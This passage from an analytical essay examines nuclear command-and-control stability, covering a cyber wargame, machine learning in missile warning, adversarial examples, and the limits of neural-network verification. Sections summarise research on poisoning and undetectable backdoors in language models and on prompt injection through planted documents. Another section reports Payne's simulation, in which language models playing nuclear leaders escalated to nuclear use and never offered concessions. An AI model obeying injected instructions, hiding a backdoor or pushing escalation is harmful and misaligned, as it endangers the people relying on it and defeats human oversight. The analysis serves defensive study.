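The calculation changes for a leader who believes an attack is about to kill him, because he has little left to protect by waiting. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) summarises the argument that a state like North Korea would need little provocation to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens to use them if a fatal attack on important strategic targets appears to be "on the horizon".

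Schneider complains that too much of the research on this subject rests on unfounded guesses about what cyber operations can do and how leaders would react. Some scholars reason from nuclear theory and predict escalation, while others look at actual cyber operations and find little sign that they have led to violence. Neither group has a case in which one nuclear power disabled another's command system during a crisis.

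### The wargame experiment

With no real cases to study, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with 580 players in 115 teams. They held it online and at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American. Most had at least fifteen years of professional experience, though only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise.

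Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the region. In the second, it invaded the rest of the country, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen kinds of action, and then answered a survey.

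The organisers gave some teams, chosen at random, a cyber exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also chose teams at random to learn from intelligence reports that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. They described the two exploits in almost identical words.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used its exploit in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
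|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Players trusted the exploit so much that just over 30 per cent of the teams without one still included it in their plans for the second scenario.

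The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear capability. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with attacks by other forces (such as air strikes), and only four planned to use other forces without it. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's reading of Canopy Wing, the Cold War programme against Soviet command systems. They argue that temporarily blinding an enemy achieves little unless someone destroys its weapons before it recovers.

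Knowing about a vulnerability mostly had the opposite effect. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. No team's plan gave fear for its command system as a reason to use nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the prediction that fearful states will strike first. But some teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability attacked the neighbour's command system because they assumed their own was already compromised.

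Other teams gave up control over their ability to retaliate in order to protect it, either delegating launch authority to lower commanders or proposing to automate it. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a computer intrusion into the command system could start a nuclear war.

Avin and Amadae worried that the owner of a damaged deterrent would still trust it. The experiment supports their concern about false confidence, but the overconfident players were the attackers, who trusted the exploit. No team had a hidden vulnerability, so the game could not show how an unsuspecting owner would behave.

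The organisers had told the vulnerable teams that the neighbour's exploit would probably stop them from launching, and some players said they held back because they thought their weapons might not work. Such doubt reduces the danger of a first strike, but a state that gives way because of it has lost some of its deterrent.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit extreme. They say that one this powerful is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised command system with few backups. Teams made one move per scenario, and nobody played the neighbour, so a bad plan had no consequences. The results on nuclear use also depend on few cases. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent is about three. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* gave players two moves and varied the structure of their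 early-warning network, so it comes closer to testing how the design of a TCB affects a crisis.

Uncertainty about technology does not always change behaviour in such games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Varying what players knew about a rival's use of artificial intelligence had no observable effect on strategy. Knowing that a rival has automated more of its forces is very different from having a tool that might disable them.

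### If nobody knows

A compromise that nobody knows about cannot weaken deterrence by changing the adversary's beliefs. For example, a faulty chip that would block every launch order does not make a rival who is unaware of it more likely to attack. If the rival attacks for some other reason, the chip will prevent retaliation, but deterrence will already have failed.

This objection shows that not every compromise of the launch system undermines deterrence. It does not apply when an intruder has broken in deliberately, because the intruder knows about the compromise. But that knowledge affects deterrence only if it reaches someone who decides on war and peace. An intelligence agency might keep an exploit so secret that its country's leaders plan without it, or might describe it to them with more confidence than its engineers have.

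### If a small chance of retaliation is enough

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, held that large nuclear arsenals deter simply by existing, because no attacker can be sure of escaping retaliation. He called this "existential deterrence". If he is right, an exploit that leaves even a small chance of retaliation does not undermine deterrence.

The 5 per cent threshold in the example above depends on setting the loss at 100. If the attacker would lose 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent, and a strike with a 3 per cent chance of retaliation is worth −25. The larger figure may be more realistic for a government that regards the loss of one city as intolerable. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a minimal deterrent with some chance of launching a few missiles can keep a nuclear relationship stable. The commitment problem they describe is therefore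 dangerous mainly when the attacker believes that its exploit is almost perfect.

Delaying retaliation isn't enough for the attacker, because a strike that arrives a day late does the same damage to its cities. The attacker must either destroy the weapons while the command system is down, which is very hard against submarines at sea, or keep the system down until the war is over.

Existential deterrence is most convincing in a calm period, when holding back is safe. In the last row of the first table, the attacker fears that it will be hit anyway, and it strikes despite a 40 per cent chance of retaliation. Raising the loss to 1,000 helps much less here, because it increases the expected loss from waiting as well as from attacking. If the chance of being hit is 40 per cent after attacking and 38 per cent after waiting, the attacker would then prefer to wait, but only by a margin of 15 on expected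 losses of nearly 400. A slightly greater fear of being attacked would reverse the decision. The deterrence Bundy describes therefore protects better against a cold-blooded first strike than against one made in panic.

### If states add backups

A state that worries about its command system could add backups instead of rushing to fire. In the example, an exploit that is 97 per cent reliable against a single launch network leaves about a 3 per cent chance of retaliation, so the attacker strikes. If the defender adds a second network that the attacker has to disable separately, with the same chance of success, the chance of disabling both falls to about 94 per cent. The chance of retaliation rises to 5.6 per cent, which is just enough to deter. The improvement disappears if one exploit works on both networks.

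Schneider and colleagues recommend fewer central hubs and more paths between the people who give orders and those who carry them out. They expect this to make attackers less sure that their exploits will work. Jacquelyn Schneider has since argued that highly centralised hubs create an incentive for deliberate escalation. A hub without a backup is a cut set of one, so it gives an attacker the near-certainty that a first strike requires.

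Building a backup network takes years, so a state that finds a flaw during a crisis, rather than in peacetime, may only be able to delegate launch authority, which takes minutes. In the model, delegation restores deterrence, but it also risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose it raises the chance of retaliation from 3 to 80 per cent and adds a 2 per cent chance that a commander launches when there has been no attack. The gap between these two chances, which deters the attacker, rises from 3 to 78 points.

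### False warnings and unauthorised launches

None of these objections removes the danger of a false warning, which can deceive a president even if nobody, including the adversary, knows that a component is faulty. Backups help only if officers require several sources to agree. Although a 3 per cent chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack, the same chance of launching on a false warning would be an appalling risk.

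An adversary has little reason to cause a false warning of attack, since it would be the likely target of the response. More plausible causes are an accidental malfunction (such as NORAD's computer faults in 1979 and 1980), an intruder's blunder or a third party. Lindsay considers a third party that tricks one nuclear power into expecting an attack by another, but notes that it is hard to explain why anyone would expect to benefit. The case for protecting warning systems thus depends less on the threat from hostile hackers than the case for protecting launch systems does.

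The consequences of an unauthorised launch also do not depend on anyone's beliefs, but few adversaries would want to fire missiles that are aimed at them. A disloyal insider or a group with no territory to lose might, but gaining control over a launch is so difficult that this is the least likely of the failures.

Saying that either failure "undermines deterrence" is slightly misleading. If the adversary learns that there is a 1 per cent chance of an unprovoked launch, the difference between its risk of being struck if it attacks and its risk if it does not falls only from 95 to 94 percentage points, so deterrence in the narrow sense is almost as strong as before. The harm is the launch itself, which is the kind of disaster that deterrence exists to prevent.

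### Doubt without a compromise

Doubt can affect a crisis even if every system works. A false alarm from security software, or a convincing bluff, may persuade a government that its weapons are useless and that it has to make concessions. Allies may also have doubts. Gartzke and Lindsay describe a state that protects others with its nuclear weapons and has a secret cyber advantage over its rival. Because of that advantage, it takes risks that look excessive. Its allies don't know about the advantage, so they might become alarmed and act to protect themselves.

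But doubt also restrains attackers. In the example, an attacker that is only 80 per cent sure its exploit will work faces a 19 per cent chance of retaliation, well above the threshold. Gartzke and Lindsay add that a state unsure of its own deterrent may behave more cautiously. Doubt therefore supports the general conclusion that deterrence fails only if the doubt is one-sided or leads a government to delegate or automate its launch authority.

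It is harder for a government to dispel doubts about its command system than to prove it has missiles. A parade or a test flight shows that a missile exists and can fly, but not that an order would reach the crew after an attack. Publishing evidence that the order would get through could help an intruder block it.

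## How machine learning enlarges the trusted computing base

A state that uses a warning program written as a list of rules has to trust the rules, the people who wrote them and the computer that applies them. If engineers train a model instead, the state also has to trust everything that shaped the model, which can include records collected years earlier for some other purpose.

### From written rules to learned weights

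An infrared satellite sends measurements of bright spots to a program on the ground, which has to distinguish missile launches from other sources, such as forest fires, gas flares and sunlight on clouds. A rule-based program might report a launch if a spot stays above a certain brightness for thirty seconds and moves like a climbing rocket. After an alarm, an engineer can look up which conditions the spot met and, if it was sunlight, rewrite a condition to exclude it.

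A machine learning model starts from examples. Each one pairs a set of measurements with a label, "launch" or "not a launch". The model is a formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns any set of measurements into an estimated probability of a launch. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error as small as possible:

average error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example *n*) / *n*.

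When a launch detector is built with machine learning, no one writes down what a launch looks like. That information is spread across the model's weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule an engineer could read. Avin and Amadae point out that developers can specify and scrutinise the learning algorithm, but cannot examine the behaviour it produces as closely as a set of rules.

*Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper (2024), reports that missile warning still relies on rule-based programs, which identify launches and trajectories and pass the results to people for validation. It describes these programs as predictable and transparent, but notes that engineers must keep updating them to handle new situations. Learned models are attractive mainly because they may recognise launches that no rule anticipated.

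### What a state must now trust

The table covers a learned warning model from its training data to its use. The last row applies only to language models, which work with text and might summarise intelligence for officials.

| What the state must trust | Example of a fault | Requirement it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples include no launches seen through thick cloud, so the model misses one | Detection |
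| Labels | Tired analysts marked some gas flares as launches, so the model reports flares | No false launch |
| Training process | Engineers set too small a penalty for missed launches, so the model learns to stay quiet | Detection |
| Weights | Someone swaps the finished file for another, or a storage fault corrupts it | Detection or no false launch |
| Software libraries | A routine that shrinks images blurs the faintest spots | Detection |
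| Chips | The chip in service rounds numbers differently from the one in the laboratory, which tips a borderline case | Detection or no false launch |
| Updates | Retraining cures one error and introduces another in a case that the old model handled well | Detection or no false launch |
| Text that a language model reads | A planted report contains a false claim or a hidden instruction | Detection or no false launch |

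None of these faults would let an unauthorised person launch a missile unless a state also used a model to check orders or handle launch codes.

Rule-based programs already bring libraries, chips and updates into the TCB, but machine learning makes the updates harder to check. An engineer can compare two versions of a rule-based program line by line and test the lines that changed. Retraining a model may change every weight, so the old test results are weak evidence of how the new model will behave.

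Machine learning adds data, labels, a training process and weights to the trusted computing base. Bad labels do harm only if testing also misses their effects, so the labels and the tests share a cut set. But engineers commonly set aside part of the same labelled batch for testing. If the analysts mislabelled flares throughout the batch, the model will agree with the wrong test answers and pass. The labels then form a cut set of one, even though the project has a separate testing stage, because the same error corrupts both the model and its test.

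Isolating the warning computers does not protect against errors in a simulator that generates training examples. The NORAD test data of 1979 had to reach the live screens to do harm. A simulator needs no such path, because its errors enter the live system in the model's weights.

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives a similar list for systems in which a language model uses other software, such as a search tool or a database, to carry out a task. The TCB includes the model's weights, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the software that restricts what the model's tools can do, the store of passwords, and any private document collection that the model consults. Web pages, users' messages and tool output are outside the TCB, and designers should treat them as hostile.

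That boundary is hard to enforce because a language model receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's document as one stream of text. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Under the exclusion rule, the document is outside the TCB only if the requirement would still hold when the model obeyed instructions in the document. If an official acts on the model's summary without reading anything else, the document is inside the TCB.

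### The missing examples

No state has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so a model has no real example to learn from. Warning satellites detect many missile tests and space launches. These show what one rocket looks like, but not what hundreds would look like if an enemy launched them at once in wartime and tried to hide them. SIPRI warns that the shortage of data on real nuclear crises raises the risk of errors and unpredictable results when leaders use advanced models to support decisions.

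Engineers can make up for missing training data with simulated attacks, but the model then learns the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator makes every missile burn at the standard brightness, the model may miss a dimmer one.

Testing has the same problem. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent, realistic tests, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that it misses fewer than 1 attack in 10,000, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 realistic attacks without a miss. A simulator can produce that many in an afternoon. But if all 30,000 rely on the same mistaken assumption about missile brightness, they are not independent, realistic tests, and none of them shows whether the model can detect dimmer missiles.

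### Too large to analyse

Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough for people to analyse completely. Of his three requirements, this is the one a large neural network most clearly fails. The program that runs a network can be quite short, but almost everything that matters about the network's behaviour is in the weights.

Testing every input is infeasible. Even a patch of 100 pixels, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Researchers have therefore built tools that try to prove a property for a whole region of inputs at once. A typical property is local robustness, which means that if the network classifies an image correctly, it gives the same answer for every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε at each pixel.

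To prove this, the best tools calculate limits on the values that each layer of the network can produce, using the limits on the previous layer. If the limits on the last layer show that the right answer always gets the highest score, the property holds. Often the limits are too loose to show whether it holds. The tool then splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one, and the number of pieces can grow until the tool runs out of time.

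An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94 per cent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

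That figure overstates how ready the technology is. The competitors vote on which sets of problems count towards the regular track, and many of the problems concern a tiny region around a single input. Only 18 problems involved the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while researchers now routinely train language models with billions. Ladner and colleagues write that verification "remains an open problem".

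Small networks are more promising candidates for verification. One set of test problems uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. An engineer can also state precisely what such a network must do, for example that it must not advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft. A warning model must report every missile launch and nothing else, but nobody knows how to express "missile launch" as a condition on pixels. If engineers could, they could use that condition to detect launches without the model. A verification tool can prove that small changes to one picture of a launch leave the model's answer unchanged, but it cannot prove that the model recognises launches.

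The verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers marked 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers, and one of the winner's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Anyone who relies on such a tool to certify a network adds the tool to the TCB. The organisers hope eventually to require written proofs that a separate, presumably much simpler program could check. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as deployed, because many tools assume exact arithmetic and real chips round their results.

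### A probabilistic TCB

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the TCB itself becomes probabilistic when a language model decides what to allow. Security engineers usually build a TCB from components that behave the same way every time, such as a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as a program. A defence built on that setting would be worth little if the setting worked only most of the time.

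The paper gives three reasons why relying on a machine-learning model to enforce a security policy undermines security. A model that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit. Engineers cannot prove that the model will always enforce the policy. And an attacker can use a computer to search for inputs that look harmless but produce a violation. The paper calls provable defence based on such a model "perhaps impossible".

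If each attempt to attack a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of at least one success. Someone would probably notice repeated attempts against a live command system long before the 69th, but an attacker with a copy of the model could practise on it in private.

A model's 1 per cent failure rate is an average over ordinary requests, and an attacker who finds one of the failing cases can use it again and again. Every physical component also has some chance of failing, but a chip's rate of wear does not depend on an enemy's intentions. The 46-cent chip that caused NORAD's false alarms in June 1980 worked until it wore out, and nobody concluded that computers had no place in warning systems.

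For the same reason, "probabilistic" may be the wrong word for the problem. A language model's answers vary partly because, by design, it picks at random among likely words. Operators can usually switch this off. The model would then answer the same question in much the same way each time, but nobody could predict how it would answer a new one.

Christodorescu and colleagues define a TCB as something an attacker cannot influence, which excludes any model that reads outsiders' documents. The Orange Book defined a TCB by what the security policy depends on. Under that definition, the same model can be part of the TCB, and an attacker's influence over it is then a reason for alarm. The model also does not meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamperproof, because ordinary input can change its behavior.

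### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a trained model give the wrong answer, often through a change too small for a person to notice. Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that researchers had studied the problem heavily for years without finding a robust solution.

A simple model shows why small changes can matter so much. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 measurements by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a launch if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves each measurement up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by about 0.01. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that they all push the same way. The total then shifts by

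10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,

which is a hundred times as much, although no single measurement has moved any further. Tests with random noise would make this model look extremely stable.

Engineers can train networks to resist such changes, but this has drawbacks. The table shows results for two networks from the 2026 competition that were trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. "Proven" means that a verification tool established that the network's answer stays correct under any change within the limit.

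| Largest change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct on unaltered photographs | Proven correct under any such change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The true resistance is slightly better than the figures in the last column, because the tool ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of photographs in the first row and 1.3 per cent in the second. But the network built to withstand larger changes is much less accurate on unaltered photographs, and most people would hardly notice a change of 8 in 255.

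These results do not transfer directly to a warning satellite. An adversary can set every pixel of a digital photograph, but to fool a satellite they would have to change what its sensors detect or tamper with its data. They would also need to know a lot about a secret model. These obstacles make an attack harder but do not make the model more robust, so the state depends on keeping the model and its data links secure.

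### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. It can make the model worse overall, but a careful attacker may prefer a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, when engineers adapt a general model to a particular job. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, so a larger collection would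 be harder to poison.

The largest collection contained 260 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. If each of the 250 poisoned documents had 1,000 tokens, together they would make up about one-millionth of the collection. An inspector who read a random sample would almost certainly find none of them.

The experiment concerned language models, not the classifiers that might sort heat signatures, and 13 billion parameters is modest by current standards. A warning model would presumably learn from closed military data, which outsiders have less access to. The result is more worrying for a military that uses secret documents to adapt a general language model trained on public text, because it inherits whatever was in that text, however carefully it guards the secret documents.

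An attacker who controls the whole training process can do more than one who slips in a few documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. One construction works with any model and evades an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Another works only with certain kinds of model, but evades even an inspector who can also read every weight and all the training data.

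The proof shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has planted one. It also assumes that the trainer is malicious. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned data do not have the same protection. A state may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), also co-written by Goldwasser, shows how to do this when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, but the heat signatures of rockets may not follow any such pattern.

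A supplier of ordinary parts can stay outside the trusted computing base if inspectors would catch a faulty part. But if no practical inspection can reveal a backdoor in a machine learning model, the trusted computing base includes whoever trains the model and anyone able to replace its weights before delivery. A government could train the model itself, though it would then have to trust its own engineers in the same way.

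### Checks that share the same errors

Warning systems limit the harm from any one mistake by checking each report against another source. The check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes. A model that examined 100,000 harmless events a year and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them as possible attacks would produce 100 false flags, or about two a week.

| Second check | Share of the model's errors that it repeats | False warnings left each year |
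|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| An independent check | 1% | 1 |
| A second model trained on the same data | 50% | 50 |

The second model might be as accurate as the independent check when engineers test it alone. It does badly here because it is most likely to misclassify the same events as the first model. If both learned from data in which analysts had labelled gas flares as launches, both will report flares as launches. A third model trained on the same data might remove few of the remaining 50 false warnings, whereas a second independent check that also missed 1 per cent would cut the single remaining false warning to one in a century.

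This is common-cause failure again, but its source is harder to see than a shared cable or power supply. Two companies could build the two models on different computers, with different software, and still buy their training data from the same supplier. Even separately collected datasets may overlap if both rely on one simulator for their examples of an attack.

Using different sensors helps only up to a point. If a single model combines radar and infrared data into one verdict, officers effectively have only one assessment, and an error in the model can override the agreement or disagreement between the sensors.

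### When operators defer to the model

The last check is usually a person, and people tend to accept a machine's answer in place of their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that users of an opaque warning system might surrender their judgement to it in a crisis. According to SIPRI, an officer who trusts a model too much may escalate without seeking confirmation, while one who distrusts it may ignore a correct report.

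Deference can be put into the same arithmetic. Say that an officer accepts the model's flag without question four times out of five, and otherwise makes an independent check that misses 1 per cent of errors. Of the 100 false flags,

100 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 80

would get through, more than with a second model trained on the same data. The procedures would still list two safeguards.

Petrov was useful in 1983 because he judged the satellite warning against his own idea of what a real attack would look like, which did not come from the satellites. An officer who only checks a model's confidence score adds no independent information. With written rules, the officer could at least look up which condition had triggered the alarm, but a large network has no comparable condition to look up. Finding outside evidence also takes time, and there is little of it if the president wants to respond before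 impact.

The model in the example is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless events, but in a year without an attack, all 100 of its flags are false. An officer who knows the accuracy figure might trust a flag too much, by supposing that it is 99.9 per cent likely to be real.

Reducing a model's errors may weaken the human check on it. If the model raised two false flags a week, officers would probably learn to ignore it, as operators in one Pentagon test ignored an alarm that was always red. If engineers reduced the errors to one in twenty years, many officers would never see a mistake in their careers, so they would have good reason to trust the model and no practice in doubting it.

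There seem to be no public experiments on nuclear warning officers who work with a learned model, so outsiders don't know how strong the effect would be. Training could reduce it, for example by including false alarms from the model in exercises, but training would help little if the officers had no source of information besides the model.

### Language models in simulated crises

A model can also behave dangerously without a fault or an attack. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

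Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported this as nuclear strikes, but the figure includes alerts and posturing in which nobody uses a weapon. Claude still used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing.

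All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear action or threat, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war, so these cases are not evidence that GPT-5.2 would have chosen all-out war.

The finding most relevant to a TCB is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have judged it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

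The sample is only 21 games, and 17 per cent of GPT-5.2's open-ended games is a single game. The models played assigned characters in a contest that one side had to win, and the results may not hold for later models. No humans played the same games, so the study cannot show that people would have been more careful, though Payne cites an earlier wargame in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts. He argues that simulations like his are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

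A state might use a language model to assess a crisis or draft options, though it is unlikely to make one its leader. If the model tended never to suggest concessions, that tendency would be easy to overlook because each option might look reasonable by itself. The danger to the TCB would be greatest if an adviser asked such a model whether an ambiguous warning was real.

### Fewer mistakes and resistance to attack

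Despite these problems, machine learning might make warning safer. People and written rules make mistakes too, and the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all happened without a learned model. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. They argue that, used properly, it could reduce accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time to decide. Much of automation's safety record comes from rule-based systems in predictable settings, but a learned model could well miss fewer launches than the rules it replaced.

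Accuracy on ordinary cases and resistance to an adversary are different properties, however, and a test of one is a poor guide to the other. Take a rule-based program that misses 5 per cent of attacks and a model that misses 1 per cent. Let *r* be the chance that the attacker has found a reliable way to blind the model. The model's overall chance of missing the attack is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.01,

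which is more than 5 per cent once *r* is above about 4 per cent. Ordinary tests can measure the 1 per cent, at least in principle, but they reveal nothing about *r*. A fair comparison would also allow for an attacker who has found a hole in the rules, though engineers can at least read the rules to look for holes.

The competition's image classifiers showed that engineers cannot always improve both properties together. SIPRI similarly reports that strengthening a model's defences against manipulation often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat.

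A warning system must detect real attacks and avoid causing false launches. Resistance to an adversary matters greatly for detection, because an enemy about to attack has every reason to hide its missiles. It matters less for preventing false launches, because most false warnings are likely to be accidents. A model that made fewer ordinary errors would therefore help prevent false launches, provided that the officers who check it have independent evidence.

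## Whether to exclude machine learning or contain it

A government that distrusts learned models can keep them out of its nuclear systems, or let them in and limit the damage they can do. Avin and Amadae recommended keeping them out. American commanders have since announced that they will use artificial intelligence (AI) while keeping people in charge. They seem to have put little of it into nuclear command so far.

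### What is already in use

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's work on AI. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. They cited cybersecurity as their example of progress within NC3.

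Strategic Command plans to use more AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then its head, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Cotton spoke of opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear architecture and of a need for data scientists, so he seems to have been describing an intention rather than a system in service.

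Evidence about other countries is thinner. SIPRI (2026) reports that AI enhances China's command, communications and surveillance functions. But official positions are unclear, so its survey of China, India and the United States draws on media, technical and industry reports. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* gives a longer list of American uses, including conflict simulations, logistics and the security of the arsenal. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and only its item on cyber defence matches what Scharre and Depp describe. There is no good public evidence that any state lets a learned model launch nuclear weapons.

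Avin and Amadae predicted something close to this in 2019, expecting machine learning to enter peripheral systems before the core. But an intelligence tool that analysts adopt for a conventional war will still be in use if the war threatens to become nuclear. Its conclusions could reach the president without anyone having decided to put machine learning into NC3.

### The case for keeping it out

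Avin and Amadae object that it is difficult to inspect what a model has learned, and also that a system acting by itself in complicated situations needs many functions and inputs. Engineers usually protect a sensitive computer by giving it few of either, sometimes with no network connection. A planning tool that combines satellite images, supply records and news needs a route for data from each source, and an attacker could use any of those routes.

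They advise states to write the ban into procurement rules and apply it most strictly close to command and critical decisions. The table summarizes their advice. "Monitoring" there means watching for intruders and tampering.

| Part of the system | Machine learning | Other protections they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Decision procedures, including crisis intelligence and nuclear planning | None | Strict protocols, secure communication, more time to decide |
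| NC3 | None | Isolation, formally verified software, backups, no external contracts |
| Nuclear intelligence and surveillance | None | Spare sensors that rely on different physical effects |
| Conventional intelligence and surveillance | Allowed for monitoring, but systems shared with nuclear missions count as nuclear | Cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment |
| Staff, infrastructure and suppliers | Allowed for monitoring | Vetting, upgrades, trusted sources |

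The rule on shared systems is the broadest. Applied strictly, it would cover imaging satellites, logistics databases and much of the network that the Pentagon is building to link all its armed services. Avin and Amadae seem to have recognised that this is a lot to ask, since for such systems they call for severe restrictions or, "at a minimum", a cost-benefit analysis and a comprehensive risk assessment. A good enough assessment could therefore override their default ban on machine learning in shared systems.

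Their advice also conflicts with current practice. They explicitly allow machine learning for monitoring infrastructure and suppliers, but when they recommend monitoring for NC3, they don't say machine learning may be used. Read strictly, this rules out the use of machine learning in NC3 cybersecurity that Scharre and Depp report.

A ban is easier to administer than a set of limits. A procurement officer can ask a contractor whether a product contains a trained model, but judging whether a model is safely contained takes a specialist. However, a product that contains no trained model may still depend on one. A language model may have written its code, or a model may have prepared the maps or target lists it uses. Engineers can read the code line by line, as they can any supplier's code, but errors in the prepared data may be as hard to find as errors in training data.

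A ban on machine learning has the least downside where ordinary software already does the job well. For example, a program that checks the codes on a launch order only has to compare them exactly with the expected ones, and a learned model cannot do that any better.

### The case for letting it in

Hays argues that the United States can't modernise NC3 just by replacing old hardware and software. He wants the country to integrate new technology, particularly AI, in ways that make the system more resilient and keep meaningful human control. He expects faster decision support and a better picture of events, but accepts that automation brings risks. He thinks an architecture from the 1960s is no longer adequate for current threats, including hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons, and large conventional exchanges between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan.

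A serious objection to exclusion is that a state that refuses a learned model fails the detection requirement whenever the model would have recognised an attack that the rules miss. Exclusion reduces the number of things the state must trust without improving those that remain.

The argument from speed is less convincing for missile warning. If a model cut the time needed to process satellite data from 60 seconds to 10, officials could start conferring 50 seconds earlier, which is a small gain in a missile flight of nearly half an hour. A president who insists on radar confirmation would still wait just as long for it. A model might save more time after the warning arrives, by summarising reports or comparing response plans, but officials would find its mistakes harder to notice in those tasks.

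Speed matters more in cyber defence. Avin and Amadae explain that attackers can use machine learning to look for flaws and to make their activity resemble normal traffic, even against systems that contain no machine learning. If human analysts can't keep up with automated attacks, banning learned models from the defence of NC3 makes a compromise more likely. That is a good reason to apply their advice less strictly, provided that the defensive model can't do much harm itself.

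### How containment would work

Containment applies the Orange Book's exclusion rule to a model. Engineers design the system so that a requirement holds even if the model does the worst thing it can.

Suppose an attack has damaged a communications centre, and the surviving links cannot carry all its traffic at once. A learned model helps to choose the route for a launch order to the missile crews. Engineers could contain it in four steps:

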